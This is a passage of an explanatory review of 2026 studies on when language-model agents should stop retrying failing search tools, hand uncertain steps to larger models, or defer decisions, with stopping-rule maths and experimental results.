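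Instructing the agent to stop after five useless results in a row and answer from its own knowledge had less effect. Only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed this rule at all, and only partly. Losing count doesn't explain the failure, because in another condition the program wrote the current count into the conversation at every step and asked the agent to weigh its options, and the contrast was still negative for all three of the smallest models.

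Letting the model reason at length before each action didn't help either. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B answered on 97% of questions with a permanently failing tool, up from 11%. But when the first two results failed and the third would have worked, it answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions.

### Taking the decision away from the agent

Under the enforced rule, the program counts the agent's useless judgments and resets the count to zero at any other judgment. When the count reaches five, the program removes every action except submitting an answer. The positive contrasts in the table are then no surprise, since the program creates them. (They are well below one because the average includes decisions after three and four results, when the rule does nothing.)

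The gains in success are more informative. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, and from 0% to 38% when the tool failed throughout. The four open-weight models gained 2.6 to 6.4 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 51% when the tool failed throughout, but its average over all six patterns rose from 63.2% to 65.3%, which could be chance with 100 questions. Sonnet 5 was also the only agent that partly based its decision to stop on the evidence without the rule, so stronger models may need the rule less.

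The rule doesn't require especially good judgment from the model. A crude detector that labeled a result useless if it shared few words with the question did about as well. Labeling results useless at random, at the same overall rate, did 1.1 to 2.9 points worse. The program can also search the agent's written reasoning for keywords that show its judgment, which avoids an extra question at every step. This kept success within one point of the enforced rule for the three models that regularly write such judgments down.

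Enforcing the rule doesn't always give the highest success rate. Qwen2.5-7B often answered too early under the enforced rule and did much better when told its budget instead. On the first 200 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 66.3% when told its budget and the price of each search, compared with 61.1% under the enforced rule, although fixes for badly formatted answers raised the first score. If searches are free and the agent knows its deadline, it loses nothing by waiting until its last action. But under the enforced rule, Qwen3-8B's searches and lookups on the failing tool rose only from 5.1 to 5.5 when the budget doubled, so the rule helps most when searches are expensive or the budget is large.

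The scoring also favors answering, because a wrong answer and no answer both earn zero. Of Claude Haiku 4.5's 284 forced answers, 170 were wrong. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, the forced answers would have scored −56 in total, worse than the zero for admitting failure. A designer can keep the enforced stop but have the agent report that the tool seems broken instead of guessing.

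The main findings held on 300 new questions and on a fact-checking task, where a guess is right half the time and the enforced rule added 12.9 to 20.1 points. They also held when the failed results were on topic but useless. All of these failures were artificial, and Zhang and colleagues haven't tested tools that fail naturally.

### Five in a row

The enforced rule resembles a sequential test, and Zhang and colleagues cite Wald as its inspiration. But they chose the number five because it gave the highest success rate on 100 practice questions, and did not derive it from a likelihood ratio or a permitted error rate.

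In one of the paper's simulations, the agent judges 99% of failed results and 45% of real ones "useless". From these rates, we can calculate afterwards how much evidence five "useless" judgments carry. If results are independent, each "useless" judgment adds log(0.99/0.45), or 0.79, to the evidence that the tool has failed, and each "useful" judgment adds log(0.01/0.55), or −4.0. Five "useless" judgments therefore add 3.9, a likelihood ratio of about 52, and a single "useful" one cancels all of it.

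With these figures, the rule of five stops at exactly the same moments as CUSUM with a threshold of 3.9, but it isn't an SPRT. If the first result is useful and the tool then breaks, an SPRT's evidence starts from −4.0, so it needs eleven useless results to reach 3.9. The rule needs only five, because a useful result resets its evidence to zero. This makes it suitable for a tool that can break midway, but Wald's error bounds don't apply to it.

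The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the model. The open-weight models other than Search-R1 labelled between 35% and 73% of real results useless. The table shows how strong the evidence from five such labels in a row would be at different rates, again assuming independent results.

| Real results judged useless | Likelihood ratio of five in a row | Chance of five in a row within seven results from a working tool |
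| --- | --- | --- |
| 35% | 181 | 1.2% |
| 45% | 52 | 3.9% |
| 73% | 4.6 | 32% |

An SPRT would require more "useless" judgments from a model that calls fewer results useful. It would also need to account for repetition. When a search returned the same paragraph of necessary facts a second time, the models called it useful in at most 17% of cases, because it contained nothing new. An agent that keeps sending the same query to a working tool can therefore judge five results useless with hardly any evidence that the tool is broken.

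The rule stops the agent too early if the tool recovers late. In the main experiment, any tool that recovered did so by the fourth result, so a tool that had failed five times from the start would never recover. When the researchers instead let the tool recover after five failures, the rule stopped the agent just before the first good result, and success fell from 41.0% to 19.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 42.7% to 29.0% for Qwen3-32B. A designer who knew how often and how late real tools recover could set the limit from the costs of error and delay, as in the warehouse.

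When an agent should stop searching also depends on its alternatives. In another experiment, the agents had a slower backup search that never failed. Qwen3-32B switched to it by the fourth action on 95% of questions, usually after the first useless result, while Llama-3.1-8B switched by the fourth action on only 17%. Switching after one useless result is reasonable when switching has little downside, and waiting for a fifth useless result would waste time.

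### Reports and actions in a grid world

The separation between judgment and action may be specific to search tools. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar gap in a very different task. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a small text maze, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. It could see the whole maze at every step.

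In the three clearest cases, the model walked into a wall but correctly reported that the way was blocked when the researchers asked it separately. These are only three cases, from a set chosen for its failures, and the separate question may have led the model to work out something it hadn't used when it acted. Zhang and colleagues asked side questions that could have the same flaw, but they also checked their result against the judgments that agents wrote in their own reasoning. Even after writing five judgments of "useless" in a row, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B answered on fewer than 1% of questions.

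Okcu and colleagues also measured the gap across 3,194 decisions. They trained small classifiers to estimate, from the model's internal activity, where it was in the maze and whether it had the key. They then inferred how much it valued each position from the moves that it made. The belief-action gap is

value of the best move, given the estimated belief − value of the move the model made.

The mean gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to move immediately to 0.268 after it had reasoned. But in positions that the classifiers hadn't been trained on, the share of position estimates that were exactly right also fell, from 34.8% before reasoning to 13.1% after it. So reasoning seemed to bring the move closer to the available information without making that information more precise.

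The size of the gap is uncertain because the inferred values predicted only 45.2% of the moves the model made after reasoning in new positions, so some of the gap may come from errors in those values. Tracking which move the model favored as it reasoned gives a more direct result. Its favored move changed 682 times in the decisions that the researchers examined, and only 14 of those changes coincided with any of its reports about the maze becoming right or wrong.

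The text of the reasoning strongly affected the move. At various points in the reasoning, Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched to that choice if it had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and switched 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the model's favorite move in 9.6% of cases.

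Together, the two studies suggest that a model may not act on what it correctly reports. The maze experiment doesn't test whether agents add up evidence over time, because the model had all the information from the start. The experiment also used only one model and one layout.

### Handing single steps to a larger model

An uncertain agent can also hand a decision to a more capable one. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a small, cheap model works through a task and passes individual steps to a large, expensive one.

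1. The small model reasons about the situation and proposes an action.
2. The program calculates how uncertain the small model was about the words of that action.
3. If the uncertainty is at or below a threshold, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise the large model reasons from scratch and its action replaces the small model's.

The best-performing score was based on perplexity. If the action has L tokens, and the small model gave them probabilities p_1 to p_L, then

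uncertainty = −(log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_L) / L.

An action of four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 has an uncertainty of 0.25. If all four probabilities were 0.9, the uncertainty would be 0.11.

Piatrashyn and colleagues tested how well such scores detect mistakes by having OpenAI's GPT-5.2 label 2,411 steps by a small model as right or wrong. A randomly chosen wrong step had higher action perplexity than a randomly chosen right step 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. For the perplexity of the reasoning, the figure was 62%. Perplexity can also fall as a model reasons for longer even if its answer stays wrong, so the score needs checking on complete runs.

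The researchers used 100 practice episodes to choose a threshold at which the large model would take over about five times per episode. The threshold therefore reflects a target for how often to use the large model, and it would be the same if mistakes were ten times as harmful.

They tested the method on 400 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and on 200 episodes of MiniGrid, a maze with a key and a door. Each episode allowed up to 50 steps. The table gives results for Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one, with the total cost of the ALFWorld runs.

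| Who decides | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld cost | MiniGrid success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small model alone | 68.3% | $9.22 | 85.5% |
| Large model takes random steps | 77.0% | $14.15 | 93.0% |
| Large model takes uncertain steps | 80.8% | $16.25 | 95.0% |
| Large model alone | 78.3% | About $45 | 99.0% |

In ALFWorld, the combination did as well as the large model for little more than a third of the cost, with the large model taking only about 15% of the steps. In MiniGrid, it did worse than the large model. Handing over steps at random produced 8.7 of the 12.5 points gained in ALFWorld, so most of the benefit came from involving the large model at all. The remaining 3.8 points are not much larger than the statistical uncertainty of these rates, although handing over uncertain steps beat handing over random ones for every pair of models in both environments.

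### One step at a time

ReDAct applies its threshold to each action separately, while E-valuator's running ratio uses all the scores so far. A threshold for single actions can miss risk that builds up over a run. If each of twenty steps has an independent 3% chance of an error, a program that hands over only steps with a risk above 5% will never hand over, even though 46% of runs will contain at least one error.

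Even accurate confidence in each step doesn't establish how likely the whole run is to succeed. An agent that is right 90% of the time on each of ten steps completes 35% of runs without an error if the errors are independent, and 90% if they all fall in the same runs. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make this point in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, and found that errors at different steps were related in recorded runs. In their tests with four models, the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number alone.

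In ALFWorld, ReDAct called the large model mostly late in an episode. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that the small model becomes less certain as it goes further down a bad path. By then the large model may have several earlier mistakes to repair, some of which may be impossible to fix.

A simple way to use evidence from more than one step is to hand over only after several uncertain steps in a row. Bailo (2026), in *System Switch*, tried this in the video game Doom, where a small, fast model chose a command every half second. A slower reasoning model took over if the fast one was uncertain three times in a row, or if the agent seemed stuck, for example because it had hardly moved for five seconds. The game continued while the slower model reasoned, so twelve seconds of reasoning used up twelve seconds of play. In 33 games, no version reached the exit, although carrying out a plan from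 the slower model helped the agent explore more of the map.

Bailo's tests on recorded situations were more encouraging. Handing the least certain 30% of decisions to the reasoning model worked better than handing over random ones, and the advantage was larger for fast models whose confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The choice of reasoning model also mattered. Gemma 4, one of the two tested, got only 50% of the commands right when it reasoned, partly because it often ran out of space before answering. Five of the fast models scored higher than that, even though they had no training on the game.

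### When to hand over

Handing over is another optimal-stopping problem. The agent should do so as soon as

value of the recipient taking over now − cost of asking > value of taking one more step and then choosing again.

The agent's uncertainty affects the right-hand side but doesn't determine the comparison by itself. The left-hand side depends on how good the recipient is, and both sides depend on whether the recipient can still repair a mistake. Lin and colleagues similarly argue that the quantity to watch is whether a different action now would change the outcome, which they call the intervention advantage, rather than the likelihood of failure.

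Suppose an agent has one risky step left and a 20% chance of getting it wrong. Success adds 1 to its score, and asking a person subtracts 0.1. The agent can ask now, or it can try first and ask only if it notices a mistake.

| Recipient succeeds | Ask now | Try first, mistake can be undone | Try first, mistake is permanent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.85 | **0.97** | 0.80 |
| 85% | 0.75 | **0.95** | 0.80 |

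If the mistake can be undone, the agent should try first, whichever recipient it could ask. If the mistake is permanent, the agent should ask the better recipient now but not the worse one. Its uncertainty is 20% in every case, so no threshold on uncertainty alone can give the right answer in all of them.

The third column assumes that the agent always notices its mistakes. With the better recipient, trying first is worthwhile only if the agent notices at least 29% of them. Lin and colleagues warn that agents often make mistakes early and confidently, which makes the mistakes hard to notice in time. For an action such as deleting files or sending a payment, a designer may therefore want the agent to ask beforehand even if it is fairly sure.

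To apply the rule, a designer needs data on how the recipient performs when it takes over at different points. Comparing the two models on complete tasks isn't enough, because a large model that does well from the start may do badly when it takes over another model's failing attempt. ReDAct's experiments show that combining the two models can work, but its threshold doesn't include an estimate of either quantity.

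### TRACE and the verdict "defer"

Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, propose to make the decision to wait explicit. Their system writes a structured record for each claim that an agent is about to act on. The record lists the claim, its type, the evidence for it, the tests it passed or failed, what is still missing and the verdict. The agent may not store a memory or go ahead with a plan until the record has a verdict.

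One possible verdict is "defer", which applies, for instance, when an agent claims that an action will have a particular effect but the evidence isn't enough to determine how large that effect is. If the agent can establish only that a detour would make the journey between ten minutes shorter and twenty minutes longer, it should report that range and put off the decision.

Chang and Chang illustrate this with a flood rescue. A prediction model gives a route a high chance of success, but its warning scores show that the situation is unlike those it was trained on. The system defers the plan and requests a drone observation. It adds the result to the record without deleting the earlier entry, then approves a different route. Deferring in this system means gathering one specified piece of evidence, whereas ReDAct's agent hands over the decision itself.

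A designer could add Wald's test to such a system by letting each check contribute evidence until the total reached a threshold. This would work only if the likelihood ratio accounted for how the checks depend on one another, because a check that repeats an earlier one adds no evidence. Chang and Chang warn that when a model evaluates its own reasoning, agreement may reflect the model's habits rather than the world. A drone photograph, unlike another self-review, adds evidence from outside the model.

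TRACE presents a design, with the flood rescue as an illustration. It specifies a benchmark but leaves tests of a working system to future work. The benchmark would compare the eight-stage procedure with a model that writes the whole record in one pass, which would show whether the extra stages are worthwhile. TRACE's scores measure compliance with the system's stated policy, so a high score doesn't bound the chance that a plan will fail.

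The designer also has to decide how long a "defer" verdict may last and what the system should do when that time runs out. If the drone can't fly in the storm, the requested observation may never arrive, and people may drown while the plan is on hold.
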